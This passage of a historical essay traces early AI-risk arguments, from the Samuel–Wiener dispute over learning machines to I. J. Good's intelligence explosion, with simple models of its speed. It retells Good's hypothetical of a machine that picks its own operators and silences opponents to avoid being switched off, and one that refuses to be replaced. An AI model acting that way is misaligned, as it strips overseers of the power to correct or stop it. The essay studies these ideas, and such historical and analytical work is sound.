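Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Wiener's warning requires neither belief, and some scientists would have accepted the second without embarrassment. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered people no more or less determinate than computers, since genes program people at birth.

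### Lovelace's claim and Turing's answer

Samuel's point was more than a century old. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing discussed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as one of the main objections to the idea that machines could think.

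Turing agreed with the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a machine that learns. People often repeated it as a claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing noted that the word "only" was not hers. Without that word, her sentence allows a machine to learn if we know how to order it to. Samuel makes the stronger claim that nothing comes out of a machine beyond what we order it to do.

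Turing also answered the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He said that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. More seriously, he argued that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A person can know every rule of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

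It seems paradoxical that a machine could change its rules by learning if those rules already cover everything that could happen to it. Turing replied that the basic rules stay the same and learning changes only lesser rules with "an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the US Constitution, presumably because laws come and go under it. He added that the machine's teacher will "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

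Ten years before Samuel's reply, Turing had accepted that fixed rules govern everything a computer does but denied that its maker must therefore know what it will do.

### How the checkers program learned

Burck put the number of choices in a game of checkers at about 10⁴⁰, far too many for any computer to examine. So Samuel's program looked ahead through the opponent's possible replies and its own counter-replies, then judged the positions it reached without playing to the end.

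Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), describes such judgements as weighted scores, as he had in 1960. With only two features, the score might be

*S* = 4*p* + *wm*,

where *p* is the program's lead in pieces, *m* is its lead in available moves, and *w* is a weight that the program can change. The example and its numbers are invented.

Samuel gave the program two ways to learn. It stored past positions with their outcomes, and it improved how it evaluated positions by comparing scores. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the program is one piece behind but has four more moves available than its opponent. Before looking ahead, the program scores the position 4(−1) + 1(4) = 0, which suggests an even game. It then looks ahead, assuming good play on both sides, and reaches a position where it is one piece ahead and has two more moves available. That position scores 4(1) + 1(2) = 6, so the first score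 was 6 points too low.

Mobility was the only feature in the program's favour at first, so it probably deserves more weight. If *L* is the score after looking ahead, a simple rule for correcting the weight is

new *w* = *w* + *r*(*L* − *S*)*m*,

where *r* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With *r* at 1/24, the new weight is 1 + (6 × 4)/24 = 2. The program now gives the first position 4 points and the later one 8, so the gap has shrunk from 6 to 4. A piece used to be worth four extra moves and is now worth two, so the program will make sacrifices that it would previously have refused.

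This rule brings two of the program's own scores closer together, which is not the same as winning. A program that could change all its weights might make the scores agree perfectly by setting every weight to zero, but it would then have no basis for preferring any move. Fixing the weight for pieces at 4 prevents this.

### Determined, foreseen and wanted

Samuel and Wiener treated three questions about a program as one: whether its instructions determine what it does, whether its programmer can foresee what it does, and whether it does what the programmer wanted.

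Samuel was right that the instructions determine the behaviour, provided that they include whatever data the program receives. Anyone who knew the starting weight, the rule and the moves played could work out the new weight by hand. But some of those moves came from the opponent, and Wiener observes that a learning machine absorbs part of its "playing personality" from the opponents it meets. Samuel's principle that nothing comes out that was not put in therefore holds only if some of what is put in can come from other people.

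The program's behaviour can be determined without being foreseeable. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all his program's new habits, he should have beaten it easily, yet it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. This doesn't quite follow, since a player can foresee a strong move and still have no good reply. But someone who could predict the program's every reply could search for a way to exploit them, and Samuel did not have that advantage.

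Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would reply to a number they had not tried. Turing knew the rule and could have worked out the answers slowly, so this shows only that people who did not know the rule could not predict the program. With a learning program, even someone who knows the rule may not have time to do the calculation.

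Whether a machine does what its programmer wanted is also separate from whether he can predict what it will do. A brilliant sacrifice by the checkers program may surprise Samuel and still be exactly what he wanted. The bottle factory's owner could have predicted exactly how many bottles it would make, even though that output was not what he wanted.

This last question is easy to overlook in checkers. Wiener points out that the rules settle who has won, so telling a program to win leaves out almost nothing. He contrasts this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. War and business lie between the two. People can write a rule for success that a machine can learn to satisfy, but the rule may leave out much of what they care about.

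Turing's paper gives another reason to expect such omissions, though he was discussing how slow it is to teach by reward and punishment alone. He notes that the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments, so a hundred of them can answer at most a hundred yes-or-no questions about what the teacher wants. Turing proposed adding a language in which the teacher could give orders. Orders would convey far more, but they can also leave things out, as Wiener's stories about wishes show.

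### What Wiener wrote and said in 1964

Wiener discussed Samuel's checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he dated August 1963, and in an interview published in February 1964, the month before he died. He did not discuss Samuel's refutation in either.

Wiener came closest in a passage of the book about the objection that a designer has built all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He grants that this is "true in one sense", but says that the designer need not have foreseen all the machine's new habits. In 1960 he had rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it there "in its entirety", so he is now conceding the point on which Samuel was right. Wiener also acknowledges that Samuel was no checkers expert and had learned to beat the program again with some instruction and practice. Burck, writing later in 1964, reports that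 the program "now consistently beats him".

Wiener also states his own warning more clearly than before. He writes that magic fulfils the literal request, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and he expects machines that learn to be just as literal. His wording covers both people who want foolish things and people who ask badly for sensible ones, whereas his 1949 essay had left it unclear which he meant.

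He also writes more generally that "a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. This is the closest he comes to the third element of the modern argument, that intelligence does not correct a bad goal, but he does not say whether a far more intelligent machine would be any different.

According to Wiener, people had done relatively little harm in the past by describing their purposes incompletely, because they lacked the means to carry them out thoroughly. A king who orders his enemies destroyed without saying what losses he will accept can do only so much damage with swords. With more powerful technology, the same omission does more harm. This argument is a better reason for alarm than the stories of magic because it explains why the danger should grow.

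In 1960 Wiener treated the flawed scoring of a war game much like an oversight. In the book he adds that generals, admirals and missile companies would all lose by admitting that nuclear war had become utterly self-destructive, and that those who assume the least secondary damage can present themselves as patriots. Some of the people who decide what the game counts therefore have an interest in leaving things out.

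U.S. News & World Report published its interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, on 24 February 1964. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said there was definitely a danger, which was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said robots taking over the earth were science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If people ended up less intelligent than their machines, he said, "That will be suicide", not assassination by the machine. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He guessed that people were using computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases, but gave no basis for the figure.

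By this point Wiener and Samuel agreed that the fault would lie with people. Samuel found this reassuring because a machine without a will cannot rebel, but Wiener was not reassured, since such a machine also cannot recognize a foolish order and refuse it.

### The remedies he proposed

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener distinguishes two feedback loops that he had not separated in 1960. When people pursue a wish step by step, the feedback "goes through us", so they can turn back. When the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, catastrophe becomes much more likely. He says he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. The handle is a sensible precaution, but it would not help the driver in his 1960 article, who had no time to use his working brakes.

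Wiener also considers failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for instance, should break down by emptying itself rather than exploding. He accepts that such devices are useful against a danger engineers understand, but says they have very little value against one nobody has recognised. His example is a remote danger that would exterminate the human race and that only a careful study of society would reveal in time. Such a danger would count as existential under Bostrom's definition, but Wiener does not say how a machine might cause it.

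Wiener's most practical remedy was to keep a human critic in the system. He doubted that linguists could write down formal rules for a good translation. One test would be to have one machine translate a text from English into Danish, have another translate it back, and ask someone who knows English whether the result matched the original in meaning. He preferred to have an expert translator teach the machine by correcting it, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in computer-aided diagnosis.

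This brings human judgement back in before any harm is done, and nobody has to define fully what makes a translation good. But it depends on a critic who can judge the result. The people who trained the claw program had this role, and they rewarded it for appearing to hold the ball. Wiener himself recognised another limit when he wrote that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts", which makes the remedy least useful for the case that worried him most.

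For that case, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that people needed systems that would work out the consequences of pushing the button under many different circumstances and "tell us when not to push the button", rather than systems to decide when to push it. The interviewer also asked how anyone could restrain further automation. Wiener answered that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, but people had restrained technical advances before, and having a new weapon did not oblige them to use it immediately. This was more hopeful than his view in 1948, when he thought careful scientists who held back would only leave the field to irresponsible ones.

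### Machines that make machines

Samuel told Burck that programs would one day instruct machines to change their own rules, and even instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. The sixth element of the modern argument starts from this idea. Samuel was not worried, because he thought a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, and people would need ever greater understanding to show it. Burck concludes that man, "as the great originator", will necessarily stay on top.

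Showing a machine how to improve requires some understanding, but Samuel's own program is a reason to doubt that this understanding keeps a person ahead of the machine. Samuel understood how to make the program learn, and it then beat him at checkers.

Wiener described machines that copy other machines. An engineer feeds random electrical noise into an unknown device and a set of standard components at the same time. Multiplying the device's output by a component's output and averaging the result over time shows how much of that component a copy needs. The apparatus can set these amounts itself, using the device's behaviour to build the copy. Small copying errors would pass to later copies, providing the inherited variation that evolution needs. This answers the critics in *Erewhon* who said that machines do not produce their own kind. The process does not supply the sixth element, because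 nothing in it makes the copy better than the original.

### How contemporaries took the dispute

Samuel continued to reassure the public. In his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, he described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Burck of one possible exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

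Burck supports him with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars (10¹⁸), at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his other figures give a total about a hundred million times smaller. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and their connections, at an average of 100 per cell, would cost $10 billion. The harder obstacle, which Samuel also mentioned, was that nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect.

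Burck does not mention Wiener, but he reports very similar worries from others. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told him that if machines really thought as people do, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". People expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing even in unforeseen circumstances, whereas a computer can handle only the situations its programmer anticipated. Samuel found the machine's lack of human motives reassuring, but Neisser saw it as the reason to be careful with social and military decisions.

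David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler had recently argued in *Science* that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Johnson and Kobler wanted people to work out more clearly what they want from machines before letting the machines act on human affairs. Burck calls such warnings one-sided and says they rest on supposition rather than experience, though he thinks only fools would ignore them.

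Burck trusts competition to keep businesses sensible, since a firm that gave up its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. Butler had argued that competition forces owners to depend on machines. Both can be right, because a firm can lose business by relying on a machine that decides badly, yet still be under pressure to copy a rival whose machine decides well. Because nobody gets to learn from the first failure in nuclear war, neither pressure helps much there.

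Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he drafted comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s for an edition of Wiener's collected works. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed. In it Wiener had said that the dangers of machines were merely "those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In the 1960 article, by contrast, Samuel found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". In one draft he said that people who followed Wiener were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

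Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel acknowledged that this gap had narrowed a great deal by 1981. He still considered Wiener's early conclusion valid, but the original reason for it had weakened, so he needed another, and he gave none in these drafts. The lack of a disaster by 1981 was evidence against any prediction that automation would soon cause one. It was much weaker evidence against the war-game argument, which was about what would happen if people let a learning machine decide when to start a nuclear war.

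## I. J. Good's Ultraintelligent Machine, 1951 to 1970

While Wiener and Samuel argued about how much a programmer can foresee, the British statistician Irving John Good was thinking about machines that would be designed by other machines. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) describes Good's war work at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where he was the main statistician in a team that Turing led. Between 1951 and 1970 Good wrote about superhuman machines at least five times, from a few sentences in a book review to a long paper on the brain.

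### An oracle, an explosion and an aim

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) reviewed a book on calculating machines by Douglas Hartree, who had an open mind about whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, however inconveniently, because they lacked only a suitable program. He wrote that a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He guessed that a machine would overtake people intellectually at about the point where it "could do its own programming".

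A machine that writes its own programs can change what makes it clever, so the guess suggests an intelligence explosion. Good did not draw that conclusion in 1951, though he later cited the review as an early statement of the idea. The mathematician John von Neumann had come closer in lectures of December 1949. He said that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while above that level each can build a more complex one and the process "can become explosive". Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under the forum name lukeprog (2012), lists this as a precursor. However, von Neumann was discussing complexity, and the quoted lines don't mention intelligence or how quickly the process would run.

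Good described an intelligence explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. Most of the lecture is about neurons, and the explosion takes up two paragraphs at the end. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). According to the career summary *Irving John (Jack) Good*, the company had hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons that learned to tell shapes apart as a trainer strengthened some of its connections.

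In those paragraphs Good supposes that someone has built a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million. Its owners can then set it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he writes, after which machines will handle all the problems of science and technology and nobody will need to work. The result may be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He concludes that the important thing will be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

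Wiener gave the lecture behind his *Science* article a year and ten days later. By then Good had connected a machine's aim with the survival of humanity, which Wiener did not do in 1960. But Good does not explain why anyone might fail to put the right aim into a machine. He writes as if choosing the aim were the whole task, whereas Wiener's war game and bottle factory show how people can choose a sensible aim and still give the machine a different one. Good mentions something Wiener told him about the early theory of neural networks, so the two had been in contact, but nothing in Good's lecture suggests that they had discussed the dangers of machines.

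Earlier in the lecture, Good defines learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for achieving it. The organisation learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. Further levels of learning improve the method of improvement, but the aim stays the same at every level. A machine that learned in this sense with a harmful aim would become better at doing harm. This is very close to the third element of the modern argument, that intelligence does not correct a bad goal. But Good never draws that conclusion, and a definition cannot show that real machines will keep their aims.

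Good also worried that people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because the useful intermediate results would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early argument for speeding up one kind of AI research for the sake of safety. It works only if the early results add more warning time than they remove by bringing the critical machine nearer, and Good does not compare the two effects.

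### One machine for the United Nations

Good returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter in a 1962 anthology of speculations that he edited. There he describes a route to the explosion. He thinks the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would need only "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

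Good expects the last steps to be easy because evolution spent billions of years on the ancestors of human beings and only about a million on human forms. Time is at best a rough guide to difficulty, since evolution was not trying to produce intelligence. Good has a better reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level. He suggests that a human head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, and that neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. Neither limit would apply to a machine. He considers whether very large brains might become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large, but he bets against it. If machines did have a ceiling, he says, the best hope for an explosion in science would be to breed human geniuses.

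Good writes that machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could also advise on politics and economics. They would need to do so because they would cause overpopulation by curing disease and unemployment by designing cheap robots. He anticipates the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, and replies that homing missiles behave as if they had motives and that perhaps machines could feel. The missile example is a fair answer to the objection, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had made much the same point about torpedoes in 1943. But it is a poor guide to what "properly" means, since a missile can home on the wrong ship as well as the right one. Good does not explain how anyone could tell a properly motivated machine from one that had merely given good advice so far.

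Good wanted there to be only one such oracle eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to join together, which would be "a possible route to world government". He assumed that rival machines would make peace even though their owners had not. He also treated the merger as good news, although a merger that neither government had ordered would be a striking loss of control.

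### The argument of 1965

Good's fullest statement, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The famous argument fills one paragraph near the beginning, and most of the rest is about how a brain, or a large artificial neural network, might store memories and meanings.

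Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thinks it more probable than not that they will do so within the twentieth century.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be far better at it than any person.
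3. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step, which may not be obvious, is that a machine better than people at design should be able to improve on itself. People designed the first machine, so a better designer, given the same problem, should be able to produce a better machine than they did. That successor is a better designer than the machine that made it, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each later machine.

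Good's reasoning has a weakness, though. He compares the machine with "any man", but no single person would have designed it. A machine might outdo any engineer alive and still fall short of ten thousand engineers working for a decade with the tools and published results of everyone before them. Its owners could try to make up the difference by building many copies, but that would take money and time, which would affect how explosive the process would be.

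The fourth step goes from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen. It assumes that someone or something will keep wanting better machines, and that each round of design will bring enough improvement soon enough. Good addresses only the first assumption. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment".

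This exchange contains two ingredients of the fourth element of the modern argument, self-preservation and resource gathering, and Good treats the second as a cure for the first. A machine that won't give way to a successor is putting its own continuation ahead of its owners' wishes. Giving it more equipment restarts the intelligence explosion, but it also gives more power to a machine that has just disobeyed. Good regards the machine's selfishness as an obstacle to progress and doesn't discuss what a selfish machine might do with its improvements. He gives an example of the behavior but doesn't claim that machines with many different goals would share it, so by the test used for the earlier texts, he doesn't make the general claim.

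Good was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could reach ultraintelligence by spending twice as much. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. The guess matters because, if it was right, people would have little experience of machines at their own level before meeting machines far above it.

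### From the right aim to a docile machine

In 1958 Good wanted to give machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he had replaced this demand with a short proviso about docility, which he left out when he repeated his claim about the last invention in his conclusions. An aim is what a machine pursues when nobody is instructing it, while docility is about how it responds to people. A docile machine with a slightly wrong aim might let its owners correct it, whereas a machine that served its own idea of human welfare might refuse correction for their own good. The change was therefore only partly a retreat, but Good asked for very little docility, just enough for the machine to give its owners some advice.

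Good expected trainers to produce the right behaviour by reinforcement, much as parents teach a child. Each time a connection between two artificial neurons was "successfully used", the machine would strengthen it with some small probability, and it would weaken a connection that had been idle for long enough. He wanted these changes to be rare and random because otherwise the machine would alter too quickly to be useful. His theory describes how a network acquires habits, but he does not ask whether rewards for good behaviour would give the machine the aim its trainers had in mind or only the habit of earning rewards, so the seventh element of the modern argument is absent.

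In the 1958 lecture, Good had even suggested that a machine might "reward" itself when it recognized that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, as a child takes pleasure in understanding things. This would let the machine learn without a teacher, but it would also give it a goal other than serving people. Good did not consider what would happen if the two goals conflicted.

Good came close to distinguishing a given purpose from an intended one in the section on meaning in his 1965 paper. He writes that people feel they have understood a statement when it affects their thoughts and likely actions in the way they think the speaker intended. He then sets the speaker's intentions aside and treats meaning as "meaning for us", the effect on the listener. That was a reasonable simplification in a theory of how brains store meanings. But Wiener worried that a machine would follow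 an order according to what the words meant to it.

In the paper, Good is more open about the stakes than about the aim. C. F. Carter had estimated in an article on economic growth that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make it redundant. He doubted that people would raise more than about a thousandth of a keynes to build one.

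If the sign were certain to be positive, spending a thousandth of a keynes to gain a million keynes would pay off on average as long as the chance of success was better than one in a billion. With the sign uncertain, the expected value can be negative. Suppose a good machine gains a megakeynes and a bad one loses the same amount. If a finished machine has a 40 per cent chance of being good and a 60 per cent chance of being bad, its expected value is minus a fifth of a megakeynes, and making it cheaper to build hardly helps. The decision then depends on how likely the machine is to be good, which Good does not estimate.

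Good claims in his opening sentence that people will not survive without the machine. This doesn't settle the case for building it, because they might not survive with it either. He also gives no real argument in the paper that survival depends on the machine, apart from a remark that such machines might solve problems created "by microbes and men".

### How explosive is the explosion?

Good never worked out how fast the process would go, but a simple model shows what his fourth step requires. Let the first machine take *T* years to produce its successor, and let each later generation take 1/*r* of the time of the one before. If *r* is greater than 1, the total time for all the generations is

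*T* + *T*/*r* + *T*/*r*² + … = *Tr*/(*r* − 1).

With *T* at 2 years and *r* at 2, the generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total stays below four years. With *r* at 1.1, the limit is 22 years. When *r* is 1, a new generation arrives every two years and the total has no limit. When *r* is below 1, each generation takes longer than the last.

No real process could follow the first series to its end, because the eleventh generation would have about 17 hours to finish its work and the twenty-first about a minute, too little time to make a computer chip. But an explosion in Good's sense does not need infinitely many generations. The first four arrive within three years and nine months, and if each is a great improvement, people might already be far behind.

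The explosion requires that the generations come faster and that the gains not dwindle. Suppose the first new generation is twice as capable as its maker, the next is 50 per cent more capable than that, and the next 25 per cent, with the gain halving every time. All the generations still fit into four years, but ability never reaches five times its starting level.

Slow progress is not necessarily safe, either. If every generation takes two years and doubles the machine's ability, *r* is exactly 1 and there is no explosion in the model. Even so, after 20 years the machine would be about a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, though people would have had longer to react.

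François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, attacked Good's paragraph in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always fitted to particular situations, and that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, tools and accumulated knowledge. He said that no human has designed a mind greater than their own and that only civilisation as a whole could do so, so a very clever machine would be one more contributor. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments and more scientists, but in his view it still advances at a fairly steady pace.

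Chollet's point about civilisation is a good objection to the comparison with "any man", but it is weaker against a machine that its owners can copy a million times and connect to everything in the library. His example of science is also less reassuring than it looks, because scientists with better instruments still have ordinary brains, whereas in Good's process the researchers themselves improve.

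The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest increases in performance. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

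This objection fits into the model. If each generation works *s* times as fast as the last, and the next improvement takes *d* times as much work, then *r* = *s*/*d*. If each generation works twice as fast but the next improvement takes three times as much work, *r* is two-thirds and progress slows down. If the next improvement takes only one and a half times as much work, *r* is four-thirds, and with a first generation of two years the whole series takes eight years. Increasing difficulty therefore refutes Good only if it grows faster than ability.

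The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that gains in ability would probably outpace the growing difficulty of further improvement. He thought a modest increase in design ability could produce a much larger improvement in the design. His example was Turing, whose abilities were somewhat greater than the average person's and helped produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one case, and Turing could draw on centuries of other people's mathematics. It is also weak evidence about the tenth round of improvement, when the easy discoveries have gone.

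In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed a system's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. As a machine takes over its own development, its ability adds to the effort. If resistance stays constant, growth becomes exponential, and if resistance falls, growth can be faster still. But if resistance rises in step with ability, the machine improves by the same amount each year. Bostrom argues that resistance might be low around the human level, for example because a machine could improve just by running on more hardware. His equation shows what the two sides disagree about, but it can't be used to determine which is right.

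Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose the first generation takes two years, with 21 months for design and three for manufacturing. Design time halves with each generation, but greater intelligence cannot shorten manufacturing. Ten generations then take about six years, instead of just under four if the full two years halved each time. Later generations keep arriving roughly every three months, so progress is no longer an explosion in the mathematical sense, though most people would still consider it fast.

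The same arithmetic matters when interpreting measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. If machines did four-fifths of a laboratory's work instantly, the other fifth would still take people as long as before, so the laboratory could work at most five times as fast. If machines did half the work ten times as fast, the laboratory would speed up by a factor of about 1.8. Both gains would be large, but each could happen only once. Good's explosion requires the speed-up to continue from one generation to the next after allowing for harder problems. A laboratory would learn more about *r* by timing comparable improvements over several generations, with the number of staff and computers held fixed, than by measuring how much of its code a machine wrote.

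In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he guessed by the end of the century. All these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. His errors about when the first one would arrive are weak evidence either way about what it would do once it existed.

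### The machine that chooses its operators

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he repeated the prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would come within a few decades, and proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that by 1980 they would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards. He argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to begin.

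In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good also considered the suggestion that people should be ready to switch off the machine's power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise their employers to pay them well. It could later replace the operators with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and finally have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, "just as we should with politicians".

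Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power, and Wiener had replied in effect that operators might not know when to do it. Good adds that the machine may influence who the operators are. None of the early steps looks like a revolt. An employer might accept each recommendation on its merits, and by the time anyone wanted to use the switch, the people in control of it would have good reasons not to. This explains how people could lose the power to stop a machine, the fifth element of the modern argument, and it is the first explanation in these texts that depends on the machine using its intelligence against its owners.

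Good does not explain why the machine would do this. He could have argued generally for the fourth element by pointing out that a machine achieves none of its aims, whatever they are, if it is switched off. Instead he writes of "motivation", in quotation marks as in 1962, and makes the story believable by comparing machines with politicians, who want power for reasons that everybody understands.

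Good was also unusually calm about human extinction. He thought that if people became redundant and died out, the society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but it would be pointless if no machine were conscious. He called this "a zombie world", much like the one at the end of Eliot's essay. He gave it a value of zero, which he thought better than the negative value of the many societies in which most people had lived in misery. Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but Good did not call it the worst possible outcome.

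### Asking the machine how to control it

Good's 1965 proviso relies on people learning how to control the machine by asking it. The answer is useful only if the machine is honest, and if people could already be sure of that, they would have solved much of the problem. The operators in the 1970 story make the difficulty worse, because the machine takes over by giving advice that people follow.

Good's own statistics can express the objection. He measured the weight of evidence by dividing its probability if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, then taking the logarithm of that ratio. Here the hypothesis is that the machine is docile, and the evidence is a convincing plan for controlling it. A docile machine would supply such a plan, but so would a hostile machine that was clever enough and wanted people to relax. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and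 the plan provides no evidence about whether the machine is docile.

People could do better if they could check the machine's plan for controlling it. Suppose experts detect a fault in half of all dishonest plans and never reject an honest one. If they began with even odds that the machine was docile, a plan that passed would raise the probability to two-thirds. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, which gives some hope for Good's idea. But a plan for controlling a superhuman machine is a claim about how that machine will behave in the future, and the machine that wrote it would understand the subject far better than the people checking it.

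The proviso is not completely circular, because it involves control at two different times. A machine might be docile at first, either because of its training or because it was still too weak to gain anything by lying, and during that time it might work out how people could permanently control it and its successors. Its owners would then need only temporary docility to get lasting control. For this to work, the machine must be clever enough to solve the problem before it becomes clever enough to be dangerous, and the period in between must be long enough for people to ask, check and act. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period. Good had seen in 1958 that a longer transition would be valuable, but he did not connect this with the proviso. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess, so advice about controlling the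 first might not apply to those that followed.

Good later proposed something similar for ethics. In a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, he observes that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and that people might need the answers before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve those problems. People would then not have to write down the right aim in advance, but they would still have to give the machine the aim of finding the true answer and reporting it.

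### From survival to extinction

By the end of his life, Good seems to have changed his mind about building the machine at all. The evidence comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the documentary maker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Barrat reports that Good wrote a short autobiography in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Good's assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, and recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

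Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". Good was a statistician, and "suspects" is a careful word. He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. The quotation is specific and Pendleton's memory supports it, but the public has both through Barrat.

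Barrat, who had thought of Good as an optimist, calls this a U-turn. The turn was smaller than the change of a single word suggests, since Good had mentioned extermination in 1958 and an uncertain sign in 1965. His view of governments had changed most. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines uniting under the United Nations, but by 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to stop anyone from holding back. Butler's Erewhonian author had said much the same about the owners of steam engines. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good no longer mentions the aim that people should give the machines, which he had once called the important thing.

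## How Later Writers Joined the Arguments and What They Added

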